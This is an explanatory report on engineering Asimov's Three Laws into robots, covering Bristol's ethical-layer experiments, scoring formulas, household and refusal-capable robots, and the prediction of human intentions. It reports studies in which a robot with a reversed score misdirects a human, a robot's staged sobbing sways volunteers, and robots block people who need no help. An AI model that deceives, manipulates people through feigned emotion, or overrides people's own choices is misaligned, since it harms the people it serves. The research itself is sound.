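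The A-robot needed the second half of Asimov's remedy, which is keeping to the choice. Asimov's robots usually fail by freezing or getting stuck in a loop. In Trial 3, the A-robot made a sensible choice every half second but failed because those choices did not form a sensible course of action. Winfield's team had made no obvious mistake. They had programmed no contradiction and had a good reason for each part of the design. They discovered the problem only when they added a second H-robot to a system that had worked every time with one.

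### Making the robot commit

The simplest repair is for the robot to choose one H-robot at random and keep to that choice. The program would have to store one extra fact, the identity of the chosen H-robot. It could still update everybody's position every half second, which would preserve the error correction that helped in trial 2. The choice must be stored because a robot that chose at random every half second would have only a 1 in 16 chance of making the same choice five times in a row.

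Clarke suggested either making this kind of arbitrary choice or having the robot change something at random, such as by moving a short distance in any direction, and then re-evaluate the situation. Trial 3 in effect tested the second option, since noise supplied the small random changes and the engine kept re-evaluating. Both H-robots ended up in the hole in 14 runs.

The robot should be able to change its choice rather than follow it "unquestioningly". If H turned away from the hole by itself, the robot should go to H2. It should also give up on a rescue that has become impossible, and it may need to respond when somebody else gets into worse danger. In all three of trial 3's double rescues, the A-robot had to leave its first target once that H-robot was safe.

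A switching margin handles some of these cases automatically. The robot changes from its current action *c* to a new action *n* only if

score(*n*) > score(*c*) + *m*

where *m* is the margin. Suppose that noise can move each score up or down by 1 point. Two equal rescues may then appear to differ by up to 2 points, so a margin slightly above 2 stops noise from changing the robot's course. If H reaches safety and saving H2 becomes better by 20 points, the robot still switches.

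The margin can also be too large. With *m* at 25, a robot would continue an errand instead of rescuing a person, even if the rescue scored 20 points higher. The designer needs a margin larger than the noise but smaller than any difference that ought to change the robot's behaviour. If the sensors are poor enough, no margin meets both conditions.

The robot could also plan over sequences of actions. The 2014 engine tested one destination at a time, so it never compared "H first, then H2" with the opposite order. A planner that compared sequences would also reject "start towards H, then turn to H2" if it predicted that both people would fall. Its main advantage over simple commitment is that it could search for an order in which both people survive, which the A-robot found only by luck.

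Planning a sequence of destinations takes more computing time. There are 900 ordered pairs of 30 destinations, and simulating each pair for 10 seconds would require 9,000 seconds of simulated time. At 600 times real time, that would take 15 seconds, longer than the period the engine was trying to predict. A designer could make this manageable by testing only a few promising plans. According to Dennis and Fisher, a later Bristol engine already sampled a subset of the available options instead of testing them all, though this is not the same as planning a sequence.

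A robot that plans still needs to commit to a choice, because two plans can tie just as two destinations can. If it replans from scratch every half second, it may alternate between them. This becomes less likely if the score favours plans that bring the first person to safety sooner, because each step towards H then makes "H first" slightly better than "H2 first".

The 2014 experiment didn't include any of these repairs, so its results don't show how well they would have worked. The case for some form of commitment is still strong, because the A-robot had time to save one H-robot, and saving either would have been better than losing both.

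### Choosing whom to save

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought it "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". Winfield also mentions that the team wanted, for scientific reasons, to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

A rule about whom to save would not necessarily have stopped the dithering. With "save the nearest person", measurement errors can keep changing which of two almost equally near people counts as nearest. "Save the child first" does not settle the choice when both are children. A robot with either rule would still need some way to keep to its choice.

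Commitment, in turn, doesn't tell the robot which person deserves priority. Clarke collects several answers from Asimov's stories. In one, robots decide by the number of people on each side, because judging people's talent or usefulness would delay the decision until the robot could not act. That rule doesn't help when there is one person on each side. In another, a robot tells a human that it must protect him if his safety conflicts with somebody else's. This would decide the case if one of the two were the robot's owner, but the other person might reasonably object.

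The team sensibly left such questions to ethicists, but the program already answered them in part. It treated H and H2 as equally important, and its scoring favoured whichever action led to the least predicted danger. These are moral assumptions, even if most people would accept them. The team left out a rule only for the cases that these assumptions did not decide.

A random choice is not morally neutral either. It gives each person an equal chance of being chosen, which seems fair when both are equally easy to save. But suppose the robot has a 90% chance of saving one person and a 40% chance of saving the other. Choosing at random would save 0.65 people on average, while always going to the first would save 0.9 but leave the second with no chance of rescue. An engineer can calculate those figures, but somebody else has to decide how much weight to give fairness to the second person.

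## Combining all three laws in one score

The robot the Bristol laboratory tested in 2014 took no orders. In their next experiments, published online in 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield let the H-robot give the A-robot commands and scored every action with a single formula meant to cover all three laws. The A-robot followed Asimov's ranking in all four tests, but the formula can break that ranking in situations the tests did not include.

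### The robot and its options

Both robots were NAOs, humanoids about 60 cm tall that can speak and recognise speech. They walked around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters could declare either table dangerous. The H-robot gave orders by saying "Go to location A" or "Go to location B" aloud. If the A-robot recognised the sentence, that table replaced its current goal.

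About once a second, the A-robot compared up to five destinations: the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the path it expected the H-robot to take, based on where the H-robot was looking. It discarded any point it could not reach before the H-robot. The A-robot could walk at 8 cm per second and the H-robot at only 3, which gave the A-robot room to intercept. The 2014 robot had tested 30 destinations. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the shorter list by citing a study of human reasoning, in which the best-fitting model had people weighing at most two or three strategies at a time. They also expect a short list to keep the robot responsive.

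The ethical layer predicted each robot's path by extending it in a straight line at the robot's estimated speed, so it did not need a full physics simulator. It also assumed that the robots' collision-avoidance programs would stop both of them if they came within half a metre of each other. The A-robot could therefore save the H-robot just by standing in its way.

All five options were places to walk to, and none was a spoken warning, though the robots could talk. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, a preprint of the same work, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) suggest that a bad prediction could prompt the layer to generate more options, such as warning a person before opening a door.

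### How the score works

The layer gives each robot a safety value between 0 and 1. The value depends on *d*, the robot's predicted final distance from the dangerous table in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

| Final distance from the hazard | 0 | 10 cm | 25 cm | 36 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, is steepest around 25 cm and almost flat beyond half a metre, so a robot already a metre away gains practically nothing by going further. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and say that other values give qualitatively similar results.

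Each action also has an obedience value, *b*. It is 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. If *S*ₕ is the H-robot's safety and *S*ₐ the A-robot's, the desirability *D* of an action is

- *D* = *S*ₐ + 0.75 × *b*, if *S*ₕ is above 0.75
- *D* = *S*ₕ, if *S*ₕ is 0.75 or less

The program uses 0.75 as both a safety threshold and a weight. With this threshold, the H-robot counts as safe if it ends up more than about 36 cm from the hazard. The weight sets how much an order matters, and it has to multiply *b*. If the program subtracted the weight instead, every rescue against orders would score −0.75 or less, which is worse than the score for letting the H-robot reach the hazard, and the robot could not have passed the fourth test.

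The two cases are meant to keep the laws separate. The score depends on orders and the A-robot's own safety while the H-robot is safe, but only on the H-robot's safety once the H-robot is in danger. Vanderelst and Winfield say this ensures that the A-robot considers its own safety only if doing so doesn't harm the H-robot or violate an order.

The layer imposes the best option on the robot only if that option scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. The dithering robot of 2014 had no such switching margin.

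### Four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code in all four experiments and changed only the robots' starting goals, which table was dangerous, and whether the H-robot gave an order. They plot five trials of each experiment.

| Experiment | Dangerous table | Order | H-robot | A-robot | Priority tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | None | Stood still | Started for B, then went to A | Third Law alone |
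| 2 | B | Go to B | Stood still | Went to B | Second over Third |
| 3 | A | None | Walked towards A | Blocked the H-robot, then went to B | First over Third |
| 4 | A | Go to B | Walked towards A | Blocked the H-robot, then went to B | First over Second |

In experiment 1, the formula gives a score of 0.08 for walking to B and almost 1 for walking to A. The order in experiment 2 raises B's score to 0.83 and lowers A's to 0.25, so the robot walked towards a danger it had avoided in experiment 1. In experiment 3, the A-robot went closer to the hazard than the H-robot it was protecting, so it accepted some risk for the rescue.

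The order in experiment 4 was harmless in itself, but obeying it at once would have left the H-robot to walk into danger. The A-robot postponed the order until it had stopped the H-robot. The preprint also reports a control in which the H-robot gave the same order and walked to A, but A was safe and B was dangerous. In that case the A-robot went to B as ordered. The A-robot therefore postponed the order in experiment 4 because of the danger, not because the H-robot was walking.

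Five trials are enough for a demonstration but too few to estimate a failure rate. The danger was also mild, because the robots' collision detection stopped them half a metre from any table they were walking to, a distance the formula rates as safe. The H-robot reached the hazard only in the prediction. Vanderelst and Winfield also treat the danger as over once the H-robot has stopped, whereas a person might wait for the robot to leave and then walk on.

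None of the experiments tested the First Law's ban on injuring people. Nobody ordered the A-robot to hurt anyone, and the formula could not have detected such an order, because it measures harm only by the H-robot's distance from a table.

### Where the Second Law can beat the First

Under strict priority, every action that keeps the H-robot safe should score higher than every action that leaves it in danger. The calculations in this part check whether the formula meets this requirement, and they are original to this report. The table gives the range of scores the formula allows.

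| Predicted outcome | Order obeyed | No order | Order disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-robot safe | 0.83 to 1.75 | 0.08 to 1 | −0.67 to 0.25 |
| H-robot in danger | 0.08 to 0.75 | 0.08 to 0.75 | 0.08 to 0.75 |

Every score in the top row should be above 0.75, but only the scores for obeying an order are. Disobeying an order can bring the score below zero, while the score is still 0.08 when a person reaches the hazard.

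Suppose the H-robot is heading for a spot 25 cm from the hazard and has ordered the A-robot to go elsewhere. If the A-robot obeys, the H-robot's safety is 0.5, so obeying scores 0.5. A rescue that leaves both robots perfectly safe scores at most 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The difference exceeds the switching margin, so the A-robot obeys, and the Second Law overrides the First. The experiments could not reveal this because the H-robot only walked to a table or stood still, and never had a goal near the hazard.

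The formula can also give a partial rescue a higher score than a complete one. Stopping the H-robot 30 cm from the hazard scores 0.62 even if it means disobeying, because orders don't affect the score while the H-robot counts as in danger. Stopping it a metre away makes it safe, so the penalty for disobedience applies again and the score falls to 0.25 or less.

Even when the H-robot is going all the way to the hazard, the two lower laws can together outweigh the First. Suppose the A-robot can block the path only by standing 30 cm from the hazard, where its safety is 0.62.

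| Situation | Score for the rescue | Score for letting the H-robot reach the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No order, A-robot at risk | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Contrary order, A-robot perfectly safe | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Contrary order, A-robot at risk | −0.13 | 0.08 |

The rescue scores lower than the alternative only when a contrary order is combined with risk to the A-robot. Given such an order, this happens whenever the A-robot would have to stand within about 41 cm of the hazard. A lexicographic ordering prevents this because it compares options on the lower laws only when they tie on the higher one.

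Even when no order has been given, the formula can put the Third Law above the First. If the H-robot would stop 30 cm from the hazard, and the A-robot could prevent this only by standing 20 cm from the hazard itself, leaving the H-robot there would score 0.62 and rescuing it 0.38. The A-robot would therefore stay away, which Vanderelst and Winfield say the formula prevents. The formula does rank the Second Law above the Third as long as the H-robot is safe, because the lowest score for obeying is 0.83 and the highest for disobeying is 0.25.

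The published switching margin is inconsistent with the result of experiment 4. The rescue could score at most 0.25 and obeying the order scored 0.08, a lead of at most 0.17. The required margin was 0.2, so a program that followed the published description exactly would not have ordered the rescue. The robot did perform it, so the program probably calculated the margin differently. In the preprint, the margin is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and a rescue can meet it if some other option scores low enough. Comparing the two best options is risky anyway, because two good rescues with similar scores could each keep the other from reaching the margin. Comparing the best option with the robot's current action avoids this.

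The formula is easy to repair. If the program added 1.5 to *D* whenever the H-robot was safe, every safe outcome would score above 0.75, and so above every dangerous one. Adding 1.7 would separate them by at least 0.2, which would also satisfy the switching margin. The results of experiments 1 and 2 would not change, because every option's score there would rise by the same amount. As with the weights in the 2014 controller, the top law must add more to the score than the lower laws can add together.

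### Ranking outcomes instead of adding them

The preprint used another formula, which ranked the laws more faithfully. If there is no order and the H-robot is safe, an action's score is the sum of the two robots' safety values. Otherwise, the score is the H-robot's safety value alone. Obedience adds nothing to the score, so it can never outweigh a person's safety. The robot still obeys because the order has already set its goal and the layer has no better option to impose. In experiment 2, the two tables gave exactly the same scores.

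The disadvantage of the preprint's formula is that any order switches off self-preservation completely. If the robot could carry out an order safely or dangerously, this formula would score both options the same, while the published one would favour the safe option. Both versions report the same results for the four experiments, so the tests could not distinguish a formula that puts the First Law above the Second from one that sometimes reverses them.

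A later Bristol robot did not use a combined score. Bremner and colleagues, including Winfield, kept the predictions about each task separate, including the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective and the robot's distance from danger. A series of if-then-else statements compared tasks on these measures in the order of the laws. The team also added two tie-breakers below the Third Law. If the human is far from danger, the robot chooses an interception point where it would arrive early and have to wait, which allows for errors in the prediction. If the danger is close, it chooses the shortest walk, because a walking robot may fall over. They acknowledge that a single score is efficient to compute and easy to tune, but think it makes the robot's decisions harder for people to understand.

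Two measured distances are almost never equal, so a strict comparison would let a one-millimetre difference in the human's favour override an order. The designer could treat small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. In this made-up example, a difference of less than 0.15 in the human's safety counts as a tie, and the option that is safer for the robot then ranks higher.

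| Option | Person's safety | Robot's safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Y beats X because they tie on the person's safety and the robot is safer with Y. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because the person is 0.20 safer with X, so there is no best option. In Bremner and colleagues' software, a rule whose circular preferences leave no best option does not apply and gives the robot no instruction.

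Ranking outcomes by a single score can't produce a cycle of preferences, because numbers are always in order. Dividing outcomes into fixed classes such as "safe" and "in danger" also prevents cycles, but two nearly identical outcomes can then fall into different classes. In the 2017 formula, an order gets no weight if the H-robot will end up 35 cm from the hazard and full weight if it will end up 37 cm away.

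Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson objected that Asimov's laws may conflict, and preferred duties whose ranking changes from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield reply in the preprint that one could re-rank Asimov's laws in the same way, and that the Andersons' duties are therefore not a fundamental advance. The reply is fair, but a robot that changes the ranking no longer obeys the Three Laws as written, and its programmer needs another rule for when to change it.

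### Priorities in a household

In the NAO experiments, an order was one of two sentences. *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018) adapted the laws to a home, where the orders are more ordinary and the harm is less obvious. The robot delivers food, particularly to old or ill people, and responds to emergencies. It runs on Soar, a general architecture for programs that reason about what to do next. *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) had already combined Soar with utilitarian ethics for home robots.

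The 2018 robot's rules have priority values that depend on the family's circumstances and on how serious an emergency is. Van Dang and colleagues modified the Three Laws so that the robot follows a set order when it selects a food, and it can recommend an alternative that suits the user's health. If a user with diabetes asked for cake, such a robot might suggest something else. This is milder than the response of the Bristol robot, which could only carry out an order or override it.

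Priority values could also help a robot choose between two people who need it at once, which the 2014 robot had no rule for. But Asimov's laws don't include such values, so someone has to decide whose needs come first in each household. Van Dang and colleagues report that their robot's decisions complied with both the original and the modified laws. For the original laws, that claim depends on how they defined harm, since it is unclear from Asimov's text whether a slice of cake counts as harm.

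### Refusing an order and saying why

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked together at Tufts University, also programmed NAO robots, but they wanted a robot that could refuse an order and give its reason. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, in Scientific American, explains their approach. They worry mainly about people giving bad orders, through carelessness or malice. In one scenario, an owner tells a robot to pour olive oil over the salad without noticing that the robot is still in the kitchen, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. In another, an elderly woman dozes off on a park bench and a prankster sends her care robot to buy him a pizza.

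Their robot runs through a checklist before it acts on a command:

- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it right now?
- Does its role, or its relationship to the speaker, oblige it to?
- Would doing it violate an ethical or other norm, or expose the robot to needless damage?

The question about roles lets the care robot refuse the prankster, who has no claim on it. Asimov's Second Law has no such test and requires a robot to obey human beings in general. Under the original laws, the robot could refuse to fetch the pizza only if leaving would put the woman at risk.

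In the experiment, Briggs and Scheutz placed a robot near the edge of a table and told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected the drop, and it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked off the table into the person's arms.

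Briggs and Scheutz think that both common sense and Asimov's laws support a robot questioning orders that might damage it. The laws support this only partly. A robot that refuses an order just to protect itself puts the Third Law above the Second. In the same position, Asimov's robot would have to walk off the table, as the Bristol robot walked to table B. But the person may not have noticed the edge, and the Tufts robot's refusal gave them a chance to say whether they meant the order, which a fixed ranking of the laws does not do.

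That chance depends on the robot stating its reason. The Bristol preprint proposes a module that would explain the layer's decisions, for example by telling a person that the robot had kept her out of a room because it was dangerous. The NAO experiments did not include this module, so the person in experiment 4 would have found the robot, which had been told to go somewhere else, blocking the way without explanation.

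A robot that accepts reasons can accept false ones. Briggs and Scheutz point out that their robot accepted the promise to catch it and had no way to detect a trick. The only danger it had information about was the drop its sonar had found.

They also tested how people react to a robot that objects. Volunteers had to order a NAO robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it had apparently just built and said it was proud of. When the robot obeyed without protest, every volunteer had it knock that tower down. In another group, the robot protested, and on the third order it knelt and made a sobbing noise. It would have obeyed a fourth order, but 12 of the 23 people in this group left the tower standing. Protest can change people's minds even when, as here, it is only a performance and the robot has no safety reason to object. A company could use the same technique to keep customers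 from doing something sensible, and Briggs and Scheutz warn that businesses might exploit people's attachment to robots.

### One changed line of code

A scoring mistake can make the robot act unethically even when nobody gives it a bad order. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the Bristol NAO's ethics extremely fragile because even a typing error in the program could reverse its priorities. The two versions of the Bristol paper may contain an example. In the preprint, the H-robot counts as standing still if it moves at less than 5 cm per second, but its top speed was 3 cm per second. A program with that threshold would never have given the A-robot an interception point. The published paper gives the threshold as 0.5 cm per second.

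Somebody could also make such a change on purpose. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) adapted the ethical layer to a guessing game between a NAO and an H-robot, in which only the NAO knew which of two buttons would bring a reward. When the score depended on the H-robot's outcome, the NAO pointed out the right button whenever the H-robot headed for the wrong one. They then changed one line so that the score depended on the NAO's own outcome, and the NAO took the reward for itself. When they put a minus sign in front of the H-robot's outcome, the NAO directed the H-robot to the wrong button, although the NAO gained nothing.

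They argue that the problem is inherent in ethical robots. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and know what is good or bad for them, and it could use the same knowledge to exploit or hurt them. A robot could be required to check its rules with a secure server before running, but they doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse, so regulation and law are also needed, and that people must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour.

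The demonstration is simple, since any program that looks for the highest score will look for the lowest if somebody reverses the score's sign. A malicious designer could also build a predictor without help from machine ethics. The argument is stronger for knowledge that is hard to acquire, such as a detailed model of what frightens or persuades a particular person, because a robot built to care for that person would already contain it. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that there were still no ethical robots in the real world, and he considered ethics for the people who make and use robots far more urgent than ethics for the robots.

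## What the robot must know about people

The Bristol robots could choose a rescue only because the experimenters had given them most of the facts. A robot in a kitchen or a street would have to find out for itself which of the things around it are people, where they are and what could hurt them. It would also have to predict where they are going and how they will react if it gets in their way.

### What the laboratory supplied

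The table compares the two Bristol experiments with the lava world, the simulation that Alvarez and colleagues built.

| What the robot needs | E-pucks, 2014 | NAOs, 2017 | Lava world, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is human | Robots the team had chosen | The red NAO | Any agent in the class Human |
| Where everyone is | Motion capture | Overhead cameras | Exact grid squares |
| What is dangerous | A virtual hole at a programmed position | A table the team had chosen | Squares marked as lava |
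| Where the person is going | Straight on | One of two tables, guessed from gaze | Unknown |
| What a blocked person does | Steers away | Stops | Cannot walk through the robot |

Vanderelst and Winfield fitted each NAO with a clip-on helmet covered in reflective beads, and four overhead cameras tracked its position and orientation 30 times a second. The two tables had their own bead patterns, but nothing about their appearance showed which one was dangerous.

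This is a sensible way to test a decision method, because a failed rescue can't be blamed on poor camera images. But it leaves out a step where a robot can go badly wrong while appearing to obey the law. In CRASAR's 2009 blog post *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, the roboticist Robin Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was only avoiding sources of heat, which include people.

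A robot that identifies people by their warmth might treat a radiator as a person and miss somebody in a thick coat. It could obey only the prohibition on injuring people, because a robot that keeps away from everything warm can't rescue anyone. A hot stove would cause particular trouble, because the robot would put the stove and the person about to touch it in the same category.

Current AI models can recognise many hazards without a pre-programmed list, but they do it better from written descriptions than from video. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind turned hospital injury reports into written scenarios and 287 short, computer-generated videos. The best models identified the likely injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios. On video, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5,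 while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap may have narrowed.

Real training footage of robots hurting people is scarce because, as *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) notes, nobody can record it safely or ethically. The paper offers 12,000 synthetic clips instead.

### Guessing a goal from gaze

In the NAO experiments, the H-robot had only two possible destinations, both tables. To guess which one it was heading for, the A-robot measured the angle between the H-robot's gaze and the direction of each table, then chose the table with the smaller angle.

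Suppose table A is 20 degrees to the left of where the H-robot is looking and table B is 35 degrees to the right. The A-robot assumes that the H-robot is going to A. If the H-robot turns its head 8 degrees to the right, the angles become 28 and 27 degrees, and the A-robot's guess changes to B.

The method worked in the arena because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the robots to turn their heads towards their current goals. It always chooses one of the two tables. If a person looked straight ahead at a door between the tables, the A-robot would still assign the person to table A and block their way if A was the dangerous one.

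Gaze is still a reasonable cue. *THÖR-MAGNI* (2024), which contains recordings of people and robots moving indoors, treats head orientation as an indicator of where somebody is walking. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Context-Aware Human Trajectory Prediction* (2022) calls gaze a great predictor of intention when the possible goals are known objects, but says it is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Estimating it from camera images takes a lot of computing power and works less well when the person faces away from the robot.

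People also look away briefly without changing their plans, so the 2022 paper averages a person's orientation over time. The average is less sensitive to a passing glance, but it will respond more slowly when somebody does change direction.

### Four assumptions about the human

Once the A-robot had guessed a goal, it simulated what the H-robot would do next. Its model of the human made four assumptions:

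1. The human walks to the goal in a straight line.
2. The human's safety depends on their distance from the dangerous location.
3. The human stops on coming within half a metre of the robot.
4. The human prefers the robot to follow their orders.

If a person takes a curved path, the robot's three interception points will lie in the wrong places. This hardly mattered in the arena, since the H-robot moved only about 3 cm between checks. The H-robot needed more than a minute to walk 2 metres, and in that time the A-robot could walk over 5 metres, more than the arena's diagonal. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 2 metres in about a second and a half, while the A-robot covers 12 cm. The program discards any point the robot can't reach first, so with a real pedestrian it would usually have no points left.

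The second assumption fails when someone approaches a danger on purpose. A person who walks up to a smoking pan to turn off the heat is right beside the hazard, so the scoring formula rates them as unsafe. If the robot stopped them, it would let the fire grow. Distance can also make people look safer than they are. Someone a metre from a gas leak gets an almost perfect safety score.

Whether a rescue works depends on the third assumption. Suppose the simulation predicts that the person will stop, and so scores the interception as a success, but the person steps around the robot. A second later the ethical layer starts again from the person's new position. It still assumes that they will stop at half a metre, so it may send the robot to block them again. Frequent updates correct errors in the person's position but not a false rule about their behaviour, so nothing prompts the robot to try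 something else, such as calling for help.

The fourth assumption fails when a person misspeaks or changes their mind about an order. The H-robot gave its order at the start of the trial and had no sentence for withdrawing it. An order can also be evidence of what a person knows. For example, a person who walks towards a hazard and tells the robot to go away may have seen the hazard and decided to deal with it. The A-robot can't infer this, because orders have no effect in its formula once the human counts as being in danger.

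Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the model of the human is potentially the most challenging part of the ethical layer, but argue that it needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job require. Their examples include shopping assistants that predict when to approach a customer and RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts them. This is a good answer for a robot with one task, but it is less convincing for the inaction clause, which covers any harm the robot could prevent, including harm unrelated to its job.

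### The lava world

Alvarez and colleagues, master's students at the University of Bergen and their supervisor, followed the Bristol design, except that their robot never learns where the human is going. They presented the work at the Norwegian conference NIK in 2017.

Both agents find their routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. They move one square at a time and never diagonally, so that one can block the other. They move at the same speed, and the human always moves first. The human follows the shortest route to a fixed goal, even if it crosses lava. The robot consults its ethical layer before each of its own steps. Six steps from lava counts as low danger, and four or fewer counts as high danger.

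In the first scenario, the robot heads for its own goal. After the human's fourth move, the ethical layer redirects the robot to block the human's path. Once the human is safe, the robot continues to its goal. The second scenario has two humans on a smaller grid, where high danger means one step from lava and low danger means two steps. The robot goes first to whichever human is in greater danger, and in the run the paper illustrates, it fails to save one of them. Alvarez and colleagues ran both scenarios many times with different layouts but give no success rate.

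The human's direction of travel was an unreliable warning of danger. A human who alternates between steps north and steps east can reach lava to the north-east without facing it until the last step. The robot therefore also needed a danger threshold based on distance alone, which sometimes made it block people on safe routes. This happened even in a test with only two lava squares, neither of them on the human's route.

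If distance alone triggers a rescue, one dangerous square in the middle of the grid can make the robot intervene whenever someone walks through a large part of it. On a large enough grid, 2*d*(*d* + 1) squares lie within *d* steps of a single lava square. That is 40 squares for *d* = 4 and 84 for *d* = 6, which is more than a third of the lava world.

### When somebody changes their mind

A robot may correctly predict that somebody will take the safe path and still be too late to help if they change their mind. Alvarez and colleagues argue this point but didn't test it, because the humans in their experiments never changed goals. The problem would be serious under the rules of their simulation. A human walking along a row of squares beside the lava turns and steps into it in a single move, so the robot gets no earlier sign of the new intention. To block that step, the robot would already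 have to be standing on the lava square, which its route-finding code avoids.

The robot could protect this person only by keeping them away from the edge when they still intended to walk safely past it. A robot that has to guard against changes of mind must therefore restrict people who still intend to act safely.

Alvarez and colleagues considered having the robot estimate the probability that a person's path will become dangerous and choose the plan most likely to save that person. They think this might satisfy a utilitarian but not the First Law, which the robot would break if the rescue failed, even if it had been likely to work.

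More recent robots can detect some changes of goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, note that most research on inferring people's goals assumes the goals stay fixed. Their robot helps someone cook one of 30 recipes. It keeps track of several sets of past actions that might still be relevant and checks whether each set fits a known recipe. If none does, it infers that the cook has switched recipes and works out which earlier steps are still useful.

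In simulations covering all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, Ghose and colleagues' method identified the new goal faster than the methods they compared it with. They also tried it on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the switch when the cook put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender.

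The robot needs a complete list of possible goals, takes turns with the cook and spends 2 to 5 seconds choosing each action. It also can't detect a change of goal until the person does something that doesn't fit the old one. The delay may waste a few steps in a kitchen, but beside the lava the robot detects the change only when the accident happens.

### How well machines predict people now

Much of the research on short-range prediction comes from work on self-driving cars. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that uses about half a second of observation to predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road 1 to 2 seconds later. It was right 93% of the time on one standard set of recordings and 89% on another. But on the second set, about a third of the crossings it predicted did not happen, and it missed nearly a fifth of the actual crossings.

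Many such models work well only on the kind of recordings they learned from. Landry and Akhloufi trained several on both sets together, without data on the car's speed, and tested them on each set. Their own model was 88% accurate on one set and 89% on the other. One earlier model's accuracy fell from 83% to 20% on the second set because it predicted that everybody would cross.

Designers often accept false alarms. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) reports a model that caught 81% of crossings on a difficult test but also flagged 39% of the people who were not going to cross. That trade is reasonable for a car, which only has to slow down. At the same rate, a robot that rescues people by standing in front of them would obstruct more than a third of those who needed no help.

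Robots that work among people face a harder version of the problem. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) used recordings from a stationary robot holding a tray. Human volunteers and AI models had to predict whether a person would take something from the tray or put something on it in the next two seconds. The person did so in 25 of the 100 cases. In the table, precision is the share of "yes" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual interactions that were predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

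| Predictor and input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, video | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| Best vision-language model, one image | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 3.4 |
| Best model of body posture | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| Smallest InternVL model, video | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.7 |

Most of the larger vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, did no better with video than with a single image. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues found that the models often judged only whether the person was approaching. The lava-world robot relied on the same shortcut and raised false alarms for the same reason. The best vision-language model was also too slow. The clips of people who used the tray ended about one second before they used it, and the model would have answered more than two seconds too late. The results are preliminary, and the comparison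 did not include the largest models from every leading company.

Other recent work supports this. In *IntentionVLA*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a robot model that acts on what a person implies, and it succeeded in 40% of interactions of a kind it had not trained on. *HINT-Plan* (2026) warns that predicting a person's next action is particularly difficult from an onlooker's position, and that mistakes easily carry over into the robot's plan. *HEIR* (2026) reports better results when a model also receives the person's own view of the scene, marked with where they are looking. This would require people to wear a camera, somewhat like the helmets in Bristol.

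### When protection becomes interference

Better prediction would reduce the number of people whom a robot stops by mistake. It would not tell the robot how sure it has to be before it stops somebody. Suppose the chance of harm is *p*, the harm would cost *H*, and a needless intervention costs *c*. If blocking the person always works, the robot should step in when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, the robot should act when the chance of harm exceeds 1%. The First Law gives no weight to a person's freedom to walk where they like, so *c*, the badness of a needless intervention, is zero, and the robot should step in whenever there is any chance of harm. Alvarez and colleagues observe that their robot did not violate the First Law when it blocked a human on a safe route.

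The Second Law wouldn't help the person either. Alvarez and colleagues did not implement it, but they explain that if they had, the robot would refuse a person's order to stop its rescue, because it would predict that obeying would allow harm. If that prediction were mistaken, the person could not correct it.

A separate problem arises when the robot correctly predicts a risk and interferes even though the person has accepted it. Weld and Etzioni expected people to find a vigilant agent annoying, and Asimov described a similar case in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". Robots in the story keep pulling workers out of radiation that is harmless in short doses, so the company builds some robots without the inaction clause.

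A less drastic remedy, which Alvarez and colleagues suggest, is for the robot to watch a person for as long as it safely can before acting, so that it doesn't pursue people who are merely passing a hazard. The robot would need to know the last moment at which it could still help. Jindal and colleagues tested models on this by asking when a humanoid robot could last have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Somebody walking at an ordinary pace covers more than half a metre in that time, which could be enough to reach the edge of a hole.

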